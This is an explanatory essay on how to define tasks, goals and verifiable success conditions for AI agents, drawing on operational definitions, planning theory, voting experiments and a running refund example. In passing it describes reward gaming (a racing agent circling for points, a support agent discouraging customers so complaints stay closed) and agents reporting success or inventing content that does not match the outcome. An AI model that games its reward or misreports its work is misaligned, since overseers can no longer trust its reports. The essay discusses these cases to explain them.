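# Task, goal and success for autonomous AI agents: how to define them so that success can be verified

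## What an agent is and what an operational definition does

An autonomous AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser, a database or a command line, over many steps without a person watching each one. Whoever gives an agent work has to settle beforehand what the agent should do (the task), what result the user wants from the work (the goal), and what observable fact would show that the work is complete (the success condition). People don't usually separate these three in ordinary speech. That seldom does much harm between colleagues, because a colleague in doubt will ask and somebody usually notices a misunderstanding within the day, but an agent may take many steps before anybody checks its work.

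People already leave a good deal of work to agents on these terms. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*). The hours measure how long a person would need for the task, which may differ from how long the agent runs. The share was 23% in March, but OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may account for only part of the rise (Infobae, 2026, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*). The percentage is also an estimated success rate, so it depends on what counted as success in each task. A vague idea of "done" is enough for a person who checks every few minutes, but a person who returns after an afternoon has only the agent's report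 and whatever traces the work left behind.

### The agent, its environment and the outcome

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot look up an order or send money. The software around it, called the harness, makes such actions possible. The harness gives the model its instructions and the latest information. If the model's reply contains a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request and passes the result back to the model, which then produces its next reply. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool request or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

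An agent is the model and the harness together. The AI company Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating both. A failure in either part can look the same from outside. If an agent fails to issue a refund, the model may have reasoned badly, or the harness may have dropped the error message that would have prompted the model to try again.

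The environment is everything the agent can observe or change, such as files, databases, web pages and other people's accounts. Its state is the set of facts that are true of it at a given moment. The agent's actions change the state, but *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry out office and software work, notes that other things change it too. For example, a clerk may edit an order while the agent is reading it, or someone else may buy the last lamp in the warehouse. A fact that the agent checked at the start may therefore no longer be true at the end.

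The trajectory of a single attempt at a task is the full record of what the agent saw, said and did. The outcome is the state of the environment when the attempt ends, regardless of what the agent says about it. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The trajectory ends with the sentence "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

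The two can differ in many ways without the agent intending to deceive anyone. The payment may have failed after the booking page loaded, or the airline's system may have held the seat for ten minutes and then released it. The sentence changes the environment by adding a message to the passenger's inbox, but it doesn't change the airline's records, which determine who can board.

Researchers already build tests for agents this way. WebArena, a set of browser tasks, includes some in which the agent must change data, such as by placing an order. For these, the test checks the shop's own records, because a confirmation page can appear even when no order was recorded. AndroidWorld does the same for phones. According to Xu and colleagues, a messaging task counts as complete only when the intended message is in the phone's message database.

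Xu and colleagues write the whole process in two lines, here with the time marks on the trajectory left out:

(T, E₀) → (τ, Eₜ, Oₜ)

Sₜ = V(T, E₀, τ, Eₜ, Oₜ)

T is the task and E₀ is the state of the environment at the start. The arrow stands for the model and harness at work, which produce a trajectory τ, a new state Eₜ and an outcome Oₜ at time t. In the second line, the verification V takes all of these as inputs and returns an assessment Sₜ. V needs the starting state because a claim like "the agent changed nothing else" is about a difference, which can't be checked from the end state alone. The agent's opinion of its own work enters V only as part of τ, as one piece of evidence among others. The survey also counts any checks the agent runs along the way as verification, but a check requires looking at the evidence, not just announcing a result.

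Their outcome Oₜ is wider than Anthropic's, since it covers answers, documents and completed processes as well as changed records. The narrower sense, the state at the end of the attempt, is safer here. It leaves out little, because a report the agent has saved or an answer it has delivered is part of that state.

### Operational definitions

If the outcome determines whether an agent succeeded, we still have to specify which facts about the outcome matter and how to check them. An operational definition does this for a word by giving a procedure for checking whether the word applies.

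The idea of an operational definition comes from the American physicist Percy Bridgman, in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). It grew partly out of a practical problem in his laboratory at Harvard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that he produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, at which every known gauge broke down. He could not say what pressure he had reached until he devised a new way to measure it. He also drew on Einstein's example. Physicists had assumed that two distant events simply are or are not simultaneous. Einstein asked how an observer would establish this, and found that the answer depends on how the observer is moving.

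Bridgman's main example is length. To find the length of a house lot, one lays a measuring rod along it with one end at the boundary, marks where the other end falls, moves the rod forward to the mark, and counts how many times the rod fits. For Bridgman, that procedure is all that "length" means: "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". He held that talk of Newton's absolute time, which flows regardless of any clock, is meaningless rather than false, because no procedure corresponds to it. Astronomers cannot lay a rod to a star, so they use other operations to find its distance, and Bridgman insisted that this distance is strictly a different concept, which ought to have another name.

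The statistician W. Edwards Deming, best known for his work on quality in manufacturing, applied this idea to practical problems. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), he considered what a buyer may expect from a blanket labelled "50 per cent wool". He asked whether the label meant half by weight, at what humidity, and whether a blanket would qualify if its bottom half were wool and its top half something else. He thought that words like "safe", "reliable" and "on time" were just as unclear, and that no business or government could use them until somebody had said how to test for them.

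The Balanced Scorecard Institute's *Operational Definitions*, a training module for US Navy teams, sets out Deming's version in a form anyone can apply, with a criterion, a test and a decision. For the blanket, the criterion is that wool makes up half the total weight and is spread evenly throughout. The test is to cut ten two-inch squares from specified places and have a technician measure the share of wool in each by weight. The decision is yes or no. A blanket with all its wool in the bottom half could meet the weight requirement, but it fails this definition because the wool must be spread evenly and the squares come from more than one place. Whoever wrote the definition had to anticipate such a blanket to rule it out. The criterion also depends on the use. In Deming's example, repeated in the module, "clean" means something different for a table used as a workbench, for lunch or for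 surgery.

Deming described an operational definition as "a procedure agreed upon" for turning a concept into a measurement (*The New Economics*, quoted by the Deming Institute). The parties have to agree on the procedure first, because a seller who may pick the test after inspecting a blanket will pick one that the blanket passes. *Uncertainties in Statistical Data and Their Relation to the Design and Management* (1961) quotes the statistician Walter Shewhart to the same effect, saying that a sentence has definite scientific meaning only if one could, at least in theory, find it true or false through "a definite and previously specified operation".

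Most philosophers have come to reject Bridgman's strong claim, and the standard objection is that a concept is more than any one way of measuring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a standard metre accepted worldwide would not capture everything people mean by length. Donald Gillies pointed out that if the procedure is the meaning, it is correct by definition, so nobody can ask whether it is any good. Carl Hempel objected that if every procedure brings its own concept, science breaks up into endless different lengths and temperatures. Bridgman had an answer to Hempel's kind of complaint. He let two procedures share a name where both apply and their results agree, and he thought that anyone who claims they measure one thing should have to show it. He had less to offer in reply to Gillies's point, and by 1938 he conceded that his famous sentence, out of its context,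 was "obviously going too far".

Gillies's point seems decisive against the strong claim, but it doesn't undermine Deming's practice. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that scientists who give operational definitions are stating, partially and provisionally, which signs they will go by. The psychologist Edward Tolman, for example, measured his rats' hunger by the time since their last feeding, but he did not think that hunger was the same thing as that time. A sick rat may refuse food after a day without any. So a definition can give firm yes-or-no decisions and still turn out to rely on the wrong sign. The same holds for "booked" and "done". If "done" meant whatever the check returned, the check could never be wrong, but faulty checks are common in software.

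### Order 1182

To distinguish the terms, suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer complaints. Order 1182 contains a kettle ($40) and a lamp ($25). The customer writes, "The lamp arrived broken. Please sort it out." The shop's policy lets customers choose a refund or a replacement within 30 days, and any refund above $50 needs a human's approval. The agent can therefore refund the lamp by itself, but it needs approval to refund the whole $65 order.

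A *task* is a bounded unit of work assigned to an agent, with a starting state, permitted means and a success condition. Suppose a manager at the shop reads the complaint and gives the agent the task of refunding the lamp on order 1182, using the shop's order and payment tools.

A *goal* is the result the user wants, which one or more tasks are meant to bring about. This customer's goal might be a lamp that works.

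A *success condition* is a statement about the outcome or the trajectory that is true if and only if the task counts as done. For example, the manager writes, "The payment records show a $25 refund to this customer for the lamp."

A *verifier* is the program, model or person that decides whether the success condition holds. The shop's verifier is a short script that searches the payment records and returns yes or no. In Deming's terms, the manager's sentence is the criterion, the search is the test, and the script's answer is the decision.

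The agent reads the message, finds that the complaint falls within the 30 days, and issues the $25 refund. It marks the complaint as resolved and tells the customer that everything is in order. The script finds the refund and returns yes. The agent has completed its task, but the customer has $25 and no lamp. The policy let the customer choose the remedy, but nobody asked which one they preferred. The manager made that choice by writing "refund" into the task, and the success condition repeated the mistake by mentioning only the payment.

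This differs from the case of the missing flight reservation. If the payment service had rejected the refund but the agent had written the same cheerful message, the script would have returned no, and the shop would have known. Here the refund is real and the script is working as it should. The shop would have the same order, refund and message on file for a customer who did want the money back, so it could not tell from those records which customer was satisfied and which was still without a lamp.

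## Task: a unit of work that can be executed and checked on its own

The assignment "Refund the lamp on order 1182" leaves open how long the agent may take, what it must avoid along the way, and whether looking up the lamp's price is part of the task or a separate task. A definition of "task" should settle these questions well enough that two people who read the same assignment agree on where the task begins and ends.

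### Problems and tasks

Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues argued in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016) that AI research had no such definition. An aircraft engineer can use physics to work out what an aircraft needs to carry 300 passengers across the Atlantic within eight hours. They wrote that AI researchers chose tasks case by case and had no general way to relate one to another.

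Their proposal starts with a *problem*, which doesn't yet involve any particular agent. A problem consists of an initial state, one or more goal states to reach, and failure states to avoid. A solution is a sequence of actions that reaches every goal state and no failure state. These states are usually partial, meaning they fix only a few variables, because people rarely know or care about every fact in the world. The goal state for order 1182 fixes one entry in the payment records and leaves open how many kettles are in the warehouse.

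Because of the failure states, the path matters as well as the end. Suppose the agent refunds the whole $65 by mistake and then charges $40 back. The records show a net refund of $25, but the agent made a refund above $50 without human approval. If the problem lists that as a failure state, the attempt has failed, even if the agent later corrects the balance. A manager who cared only about the final balance could leave it off the list, and the same path would then be a solution.

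A problem becomes a *task* when somebody assigns it to an agent. Thórisson and colleagues include how the agent learns about the problem as part of the task. The agent may get a full description in advance, some additional hints, or only a reward signal as it reaches certain states. Two agents can therefore face the same problem but have different tasks. An agent that reads "refund the lamp on order 1182" has an easier task than one that sees only the customer's "Please sort it out", even if the manager wants the same payment record from both.

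They also hold that every realistic task has a deadline and an energy budget. Acting and thinking both use time and energy, so leaving these limits out of a task means treating both as infinite. Their example is a vehicle on a frictionless surface that starts at position 2 with 10 units of energy and has to pass position 10 in under 5 seconds with some energy left. At full power it arrives in 2.863 seconds, but it uses all its energy in the first second and coasts the rest. At a power of 0.15 it keeps 8.52 units but takes 9.865 seconds.

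Neither run meets the goal as stated, since one ends with no energy and the other is almost five seconds late. By the same equations, a run at a steady power of 2.25 would succeed, arriving after about 4 seconds with about 1 unit of energy left. If we drop either the deadline or the budget, one of the failed runs becomes a success. For a software agent, the corresponding limits are on time, model calls and money. Without them, an agent can keep retrying, and we may never be able to call the attempt a failure.

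What an agent *may* do must be defined separately from what it can do. In this theory, the agent's body is a list of the variables it can read and those it can change. The shop's agent can send any amount through the payment tool, but it may send only up to $50 without approval. The definition of a task in the previous section therefore includes permitted means. Failure states can express the same limit, but only if someone specifies them.

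### Primitive and compound tasks

So far, a task can be any size, since "refund the lamp" and "run the complaints desk for a month" both have starting states and goal states. Researchers in automated planning handle this with hierarchical task networks (HTNs), which distinguish primitive tasks, actions the agent can carry out directly, from compound tasks, which have to be broken into parts. The planner replaces each compound task with smaller ones, following a recipe somebody wrote beforehand, until only primitive tasks remain. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) describes the result as a tree, with primitive tasks as the leaves and compound tasks as the inner nodes.

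The recipe is called a "method". In *HDDL* (2019), a language for writing such planning problems, a method consists of the compound task's name, the network of tasks that may replace it, and constraints on the variables. For example, a method could replace "refund an item" with finding the price, checking the policy, paying, and telling the customer, and require the payment to equal the price found. The tasks need only a partial order, so the agent can find the price and check the policy in either order, as long as it does both before it pays.

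*Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) points out that the planner therefore searches for actions that accomplish the initial network of tasks, rather than actions that lead from the initial state to a goal state. In the standard version, a compound task is only a name, with no statement of what should be true once it is complete. "Resolve the complaint" can then be broken down correctly into four steps that all succeed while the complaint remains unresolved. *More than a Name?*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, discusses versions that give compound tasks their own preconditions and effects. Whoever writes a method can use these to check that its steps achieve what the task's name describes.

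The line between primitive and compound tasks is also less firm than the tree suggests. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) notes that the planner SIPE-2 uses a single structure for both. A task is primitive because the person who wrote the plan had no reason to break it down further. For example, a payment may take the agent one tool call but require a long series of operations inside the payment service.

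Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, has a unit of work with explicit edges. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call it an option. (MDPs are Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice.) An option has three components:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state;
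- a termination condition β, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state.

The option "open the door" can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. A single action is an option that always lasts one step, so the same definition covers units of any size.

One option can follow another only if the earlier one stops in a state in the later one's initiation set. If an agent gives up looking for the lamp's price without finding it, it can't start "pay".

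An option can also stop without having succeeded. Sutton and colleagues describe a robot whose docking option ends when it has docked with its battery charger or when it strays to a place where the charger is out of sight. An option can also time out, if its termination condition depends on how long it has been running as well as on the current state. So β determines when an attempt ends, and checking whether it succeeded takes a separate test. The usual harness's termination condition is that the model's reply contains no tool request, which gives no information about the refund.

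### What makes a unit minimal

A minimal task is the smallest piece of work that somebody can assign, check and, if necessary, assign again without changing the rest of the work. Its inputs must be complete. *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (Guo, Miao et al., 2025) tests agents that operate phones and defines an atomic subtask as a command, its parameters and the environment in which to carry it out. "Search tomorrow's Shanghai weather using Chrome" has all of these. "Search the weather" lacks the day and the city, so the agent would have to find them elsewhere or make them up. The paper does not divide the search further into clicks.

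The agent also needs the means and the authority to finish the task. "Refund the whole of order 1182" doesn't meet this condition, because the agent has to wait for a human's approval halfway through. The approval is the sensible place to split it into two tasks. The first ends when a request for $65 is waiting in the manager's queue, and the second starts when the approval is on record and ends with the payment.

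The work also has to end in a state that somebody can observe. *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) builds this requirement into its basic unit, the operation. An operation has a goal, an input that triggers it, an action, and feedback that shows whether the goal has been reached. In the classic example of hammering a nail, a person checks whether the nail is flush, strikes it if it isn't, and stops when it is. The instruction "Consider the customer's complaint" has no such observable end state. If the agent has to write down which remedy the customer asked for and quote the words that support its answer, a reviewer can inspect the result.

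Finally, it must be possible to judge and retry the unit by itself. If the payment service is down, the agent should be able to try the refund again later without repeating the price lookup. But if the first payment went through and only the confirmation was lost, a retry pays the customer twice. The agent can avoid this by searching the records for an existing refund before it pays.

How far to break down a task depends on who does it. Annett stresses that performance depends on the operator as well as the system, so a training programme for novices needs much more detail than a study of experienced staff. A joiner can follow the single instruction "chamfer the edge", but a beginner has to learn steps such as securing the piece and finding a suitable file. Similarly, a better model may be able to handle as one task what an older model needed split into five.

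The size of the unit also depends on what the verifier can check. The shop's script can search the payment records, but it can't check whether the message to the customer is polite. A person could check the refund and the message together, but a shop that has only the script must make them separate tasks and find another way to check the message. If no available verifier can inspect the state between two steps, splitting them into separate tasks doesn't let anyone check more.

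Issuing the refund takes four steps: the agent finds the lamp's price, checks the shop's policy, pays $25, and confirms that the refund appears in the records. For the shop's script and a reliable agent, these steps are one task. The lookups leave nothing in the payment records, and an agent whose attempt fails can repeat them in seconds, so making them separate tasks would add handovers without adding a check.

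The policy check becomes a separate task if the shop wants evidence that the agent made it, because the payment record is the same whether the agent checked the policy or guessed correctly. The agent would then have to record the order date and the rule it applied. Separating the price lookup also makes sense for an agent that often mixes up items, since catching a wrong price before the payment takes almost no effort. The confirmation makes little sense as a separate task, because it is the verifier's job. The refund is therefore one task for this agent and this script, and two or three in a shop with a weaker agent or stricter record-keeping.

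### When to stop dividing

Annett developed hierarchical task analysis with K. D. Duncan and others in the 1960s, at first to train people who ran processes in the steel and petrochemical industries. An analyst can keep dividing operations indefinitely, so the method needs a rule for stopping. Annett and Duncan's rule, published in 1967, is to stop when the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure is acceptable.

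They had human operators in mind, but the rule also applies to agents. Suppose the shop's agent chooses the wrong remedy in 10% of complaints, and each mistake costs the shop $30 in postage and goodwill. It also sends one refund in a thousand to the wrong account, losing $25 each time. The expected loss is $3 per complaint from wrong remedies and 2.5 cents per refund from wrong payments. The shop should break the choice of remedy into smaller steps, which may reveal that the agent never asks customers which remedy they prefer. It can keep the payment as a single task. If each refund were $25,000, the same error rate would produce an expected loss of $25 per refund, and the payment would be worth breaking down too.

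The reasoning behind this comes partly from Alphonse Chapanis's work on human-machine systems. When the errors of a system's components are uncorrelated, the variance of the system's error is the sum of their variances. If two components have typical errors of 3 and 1, the total variance is 9 + 1 = 10. Halving the larger error reduces the total to 3.25, while halving the smaller one reduces it only to 9.25. An analyst who divides everything equally finely will therefore spend much of the effort on parts where little can be gained.

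Annett admits that the probability and the cost are often only estimates because data are lacking. The rule is also weaker when steps depend on one another, as an agent's often do, because it is applied to each operation separately. A 1% chance of failure may be acceptable for one step but not for each of a hundred steps in a row.

### How errors accumulate

If each of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99 and the work needs all of them, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The chance of having made no error falls below one half at the 69th step. If each step fails once in a thousand times instead, the chain can be about ten times as long for the same chance of success, since 0.999^1000 is also about 0.37. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. Real agents sometimes notice a mistake and recover, but an early mistake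 can make later ones more likely.

Dividing the work into smaller tasks doesn't improve these odds by itself, because it also creates more places to fail. It helps when something can catch an error in one task before the next task relies on it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this idea to an extreme with a system named MAKER, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*.

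They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^D − 1 moves with D disks, or 1,048,575 moves with 20. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models that had to produce the whole solution by themselves could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero beyond that.

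MAKER makes a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no earlier history. The model replies with one move and the resulting position. The harness discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format, because these are signs of confusion. Replies longer than about 700 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) were wrong about one time in ten, compared with roughly one in a thousand for shorter replies. Each remaining reply counts as a vote. The harness collects votes until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then adopts that answer and passes the new position to the next call.

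Let p be the probability that a single vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes are for the same answer. Each vote of lead multiplies the odds in favour of the leading answer by p/(1−p), so a lead of k makes the odds (p/(1−p))^k to 1. The probability that the right answer wins the vote is therefore

p_sub = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

If the whole job has s steps and each subtask contains m of them, there are s/m votes to win, and the probability of winning them all is

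p_full = (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)^(−s/m)

With p = 0.999, one step per subtask and 1,048,575 steps, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Wrong steps expected in the run | Chance of no errors at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1,049 | practically 0 |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | about 1.05 | about 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | about 0.001 | about 99.9% |

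With k = 1, the first vote decides each step, so the run is a long chain with no error correction. The k needed for a given reliability grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so a much longer job needs only a few more votes per step.

The formula for p_full may seem to favour large subtasks, because a larger m leaves fewer votes to win. The argument for small ones is about cost. Two replies that each contain many moves count as the same answer only if every move matches, and a reply with m moves is entirely right with probability p^m. If c is the price of generating one step, the expected cost is approximately

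c · s · k / (p^(m−1) · (2p−1))

which grows exponentially with m. With p = 0.999 and k held fixed, subtasks of 100 steps cost about 10% more than single steps, subtasks of 1,000 cost 2.7 times as much, and subtasks of 10,000 cost about 22,000 times as much. With p = 0.9, even subtasks of 100 steps multiply the cost by about 34,000. By this formula a model that seldom errs could handle a hundred moves at once without much waste. The formula is generous to large subtasks, however. It assumes a single wrong alternative, and it keeps p constant, although Meyerson and colleagues note that models become less reliable as their context fills up.

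The full run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with k = 3. o3-mini made fewer errors per step but would have cost more overall. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Step 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong replies that the paper prints for this step, the model read a peg from the wrong end and mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. Two of these replies proposed the same illegal move but described the resulting position differently, so the harness counted them as votes for different answers.

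The run shows that a model can reliably carry out a very long plan, but not that it can make one. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance to test execution separately from planning. In a preliminary experiment, they also let models split the problems and vote on the splits. This worked on multiplication, with a perfect score for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit ones, but arithmetic is much more neatly structured than most work.

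Voting also required answers that match exactly. That is practical for the puzzle, where a move is three numbers, but two equally good apologies to a customer will rarely use the same words. Another model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but it would make errors of its own.

Voting also required the errors to be mostly independent. When gpt-4.1-mini attempted the same 10,000 sampled steps twice, it never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than chance would predict, unless the harness threw out the long and badly formatted replies. Voting measures agreement, so it can't catch a mistake that most of the replies share. For example, a hundred copies of the shop's agent, all instructed to refund the lamp, would vote for the refund whatever the customer wanted.

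### The case against ever smaller units

MAKER could do without the history because the position of the disks contains everything the next move depends on. In most work, the current state doesn't contain everything the next step needs. If the customer mentions that the lamp is a present for Saturday, a subtask that receives only "lamp, $25" lacks the fact needed to choose a useful remedy. Guo and colleagues found that phone agents that could do simple subtasks often failed at combinations of them. Some agents did not carry a result from one subtask to the next and invented content to fill the gap, and some dropped parts of the instruction.

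The same agents did better when a person split the combined instruction into separate subtasks, so the results don't count against division itself. A scheduling system that split the instruction automatically and kept a memory of intermediate results improved success rates by 24% to 40%. The damage seems to come from losing information between subtasks, which a good handover can prevent.

However, each handover needs instructions, a check and some record of the result. MAKER had to collect at least three votes for every move, so it sent the same rules and strategy to the model more than three million times. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd and Belle, 2024), a review for people who build agents, warns that smaller tasks are not always better. It cites research in which putting several tasks into one prompt improved performance on all of them and used less context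 overall. It recommends experimenting to find how many tasks to combine in each application, and suggests that it may be easier to start with the smallest tasks and join them than to start with large ones and split them.

Doing each task more carefully does not help if the fault is in how the tasks fit together. Suppose the shop assigns refunds to one agent and replacements to another, and both read the complaint about order 1182. One refunds $25 and the other sends a new lamp. Both agents complete their tasks and pass their checks, but the shop has compensated the customer twice. The policy allows a refund or a replacement but not both, and neither agent's task includes that restriction.

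"Resolve the complaint" therefore needs its own success condition, similar to the effects Bercher and colleagues discuss for compound tasks. Sypherd and Belle likewise recommend evaluating each step after it runs and the whole plan at the end. The shop could add a line to its script requiring exactly one remedy on record for the lamp. That would catch the double compensation, but not a single remedy of the wrong kind.

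## Goal: what the user wants the work to achieve

The refund on order 1182 fits the manager's task exactly, so if it was the wrong remedy, it was wrong when judged against the goal, not the task. The goal is the result the user wants. In easy cases, it matches the wording of the request, the task, and what the agent learned to do in training, so people often confuse them.

### What the goal is not

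The wording of a request is only evidence of the goal. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (Hartmann and Koller, 2024) separates the wording from the conditions that count as reaching the goal. An agent can work out from "Checkmate the king" which board positions would qualify, but "Win the game" gives no information about them. A request for a playlist long enough for today's workout falls in between, because the agent first has to find out how long the workout is. The customer's "Please sort it out" is harder still, because the shop may have no record of the remedy she wants.

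The task is a means to the customer's goal, and the manager can replace the task without changing the goal. If the payment service is down, for example, the manager may send a new lamp instead. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, makes a similar distinction between an agent's mission and the more specific goals it pursues to carry out that mission. A self-driving car has the same mission on a highway and in a city centre, but may pursue different goals in each.

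The reward is a number that a training process uses to adjust an agent's behaviour. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an agent that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for its score, so it circled endlessly for a high score without finishing. A better reward might have prevented this. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that a reward function can encode any behaviour we want, including following instructions, serving a person's well-being or acting on values. But the designer still has to decide which to encode.

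Even a well-chosen reward doesn't determine what the trained agent pursues. Suppose a developer rewards the shop's agent for every complaint that the customer doesn't reopen. The agent might learn to solve problems or to write messages so final that customers give up. Both habits earn the same reward if they keep complaints closed during training. We can investigate which habit the agent learned, but the answer doesn't change what the customer wants.

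### From instructions to values

"What the user wants" can mean several things. Gabriel distinguishes six targets for an AI system, mostly for the simple situation of one person and one agent. We can show where they differ by treating the customer as that person and adding some facts to the case.

When the customer writes "Please sort it out", she means that the shop should send the same lamp again. But after her last three damaged deliveries, she took a refund. She doesn't know that the switch on this model usually fails within a year. If she knew, she would want the brass model, which costs the same. The brass shade gets hot enough to burn her hand when she reads in bed, but she knows this and doesn't mind. A third model stays cool, but the shop has promised the last one to a man who has waited a month for it.

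| Target | The agent does what | On order 1182 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the customer tells it to do | Either remedy, since "sort it out" fits both |
| Expressed intentions | she means by her words | Sends the same lamp again |
| Revealed preferences | her behaviour shows she prefers | Refunds $25 |
| Informed preferences | she would want if she were rational and informed | Sends the brass lamp |
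| Interests | is objectively best for her | Sends the cool lamp |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines it | Keeps the cool lamp for the man, tells her about the other two, and lets her choose |

Instructions fail when an agent takes them too literally. Gabriel's example is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got what he asked for. An agent that follows intentions avoids this problem, but it needs to know a lot about language and customs to understand what people mean. People's intentions may also be harmful or based on a mistake. The customer's is based on a mistake because she doesn't know about the switch.

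The agent can observe the customer's behaviour, but many different preferences could explain the same choices. She may dislike replacements, or her last three orders may have been gifts whose replacements would have arrived too late. Her choices also reveal little about situations she has rarely faced. Gabriel adds Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities may come to accept less, so their choices are a poor guide to what they want or deserve. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough.

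Asking what the customer would want if she were rational and informed corrects the mistake about the switch. It doesn't rule out harmful wishes, because a fully informed person can still want to hurt herself or somebody else. Aiming at her interests addresses self-harm, and Gabriel thinks people broadly agree on the core of well-being, such as health, security and social relationships. But she isn't entitled to everything that would be good for her, such as the last cool lamp.

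Gabriel therefore favours values, because moral principles can let people direct their own actions within limits. For example, John Stuart Mill's principle lets people act as they wish unless they harm someone else. This leaves the problem of who should choose the principles.

For an agent doing a task, "the result the user wants" is closest to expressed intentions, and the higher targets are more useful as corrections. If the agent tells the customer about the switch, she can ask for the brass lamp, and her informed preference becomes her expressed intention. Nobody has to model what an ideal version of her would choose. Her interests justify a warning about the hot shade, but they hardly justify sending a lamp she doesn't want, because she is an adult and can decide for herself. The promise to the other customer limits what she can have. Intentions are also more practical to work with,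 because the shop can ask the customer what she meant but could argue indefinitely about what is best for her.

### Reaching a state and keeping it

An achievement goal is to bring about a state, such as the customer having a working lamp. A maintenance goal is to preserve a state, such as the website being up. Sifakis calls these transient and invariant goals. A car can drop the transient goal of charging its battery to 80% once the battery reaches that level, but avoiding collisions is an invariant goal that always applies.

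Sifakis argues that an agent needs both invariant and transient goals. Invariant goals prevent harm but don't ensure progress. For example, a car that never leaves the garage meets its safety goals. Likewise, an agent that refuses every refund will never break the shop's $50 rule, but it won't help any customers. Transient goals ensure progress but allow harm on the way.

Thórisson and colleagues argue that there is only one kind of goal, because any state in the physical world has to last at least long enough for somebody to detect it. On this view, achievement and maintenance goals differ only in how long the state has to last compared with the whole task. It may be brief for an achievement goal but has to last longer for a maintenance goal.

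Suppose the agent has a period of length T, and the state must hold without a break for a length of time d. The agent succeeds if the state holds from t to t + d for some starting time t between 0 and T − d. For charging a battery, d is the brief time the sensor needs to read 80%, so almost the whole period is available for failed attempts. If d equals T, the state must hold throughout, so the agent cannot fail even once.

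"Keep the website up" doesn't specify T, so suppose we set both T and d to 30 days. If the site goes down for a minute on the first night, the agent has failed whatever it does for the rest of the month, even though the owner still wants it to restore the site. Website owners therefore usually allow some downtime. A target of 99.9% uptime over 30 days permits a total of 43.2 minutes of downtime, which may be spread over several outages. The length of an unbroken stretch can't express such a target, so the condition needs another parameter.

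The owner also has to say what "up" means and how often to check. A script that requests the front page once a minute can miss a 40-second outage, and it doesn't test whether customers can pay.

Thórisson and colleagues' argument holds for tasks the owner can assign, such as keeping the site up for October within the agreed limit. Each such task comes to an end, and the owner can judge it. The goal behind these tasks has no end date, so the owner can only ever say that it has been met so far. The customer's goal is partly like this too, because she wants a lamp that still works next month.

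### What a request leaves open

A request is underspecified when it leaves open a choice that matters. Every request leaves something open, but some choices don't matter, such as which box a customer's lamp comes in. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a detail matters by removing it from a request and running agents on what remains. If the agents always fail, the detail was critical. If they sometimes succeed and their results vary, it mattered to some extent. If they reliably succeed in the same way, they could infer the detail.

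A request can leave out a detail without seeming incomplete. Without the age range, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", which is a complete request for something else, so an agent has no reason to ask about age. Pu and colleagues excluded such cases from their experiment, but real users can omit details this way.

The experiment used 285 shortened requests from three existing tests of agents. Agents attempted each request with and without a tool for asking the user questions. A language model played the user. It was given the original request and answered questions only about the details the researchers removed. The table gives the results for 100 requests from MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use. A request counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

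| Model | Full request | Details removed, no questions | Details removed, questions allowed | Attempts in which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The drop from the first column to the second partly reflects how the researchers chose the requests. They kept only tasks that three of these models could already do, and in half the shortened versions they removed a detail whose absence had made every trial run fail. The gain from asking is better evidence, because it comes from comparing results on the same shortened requests. That gain may still be larger than it would be in practice, because the user in this test always replied and knew the answer.

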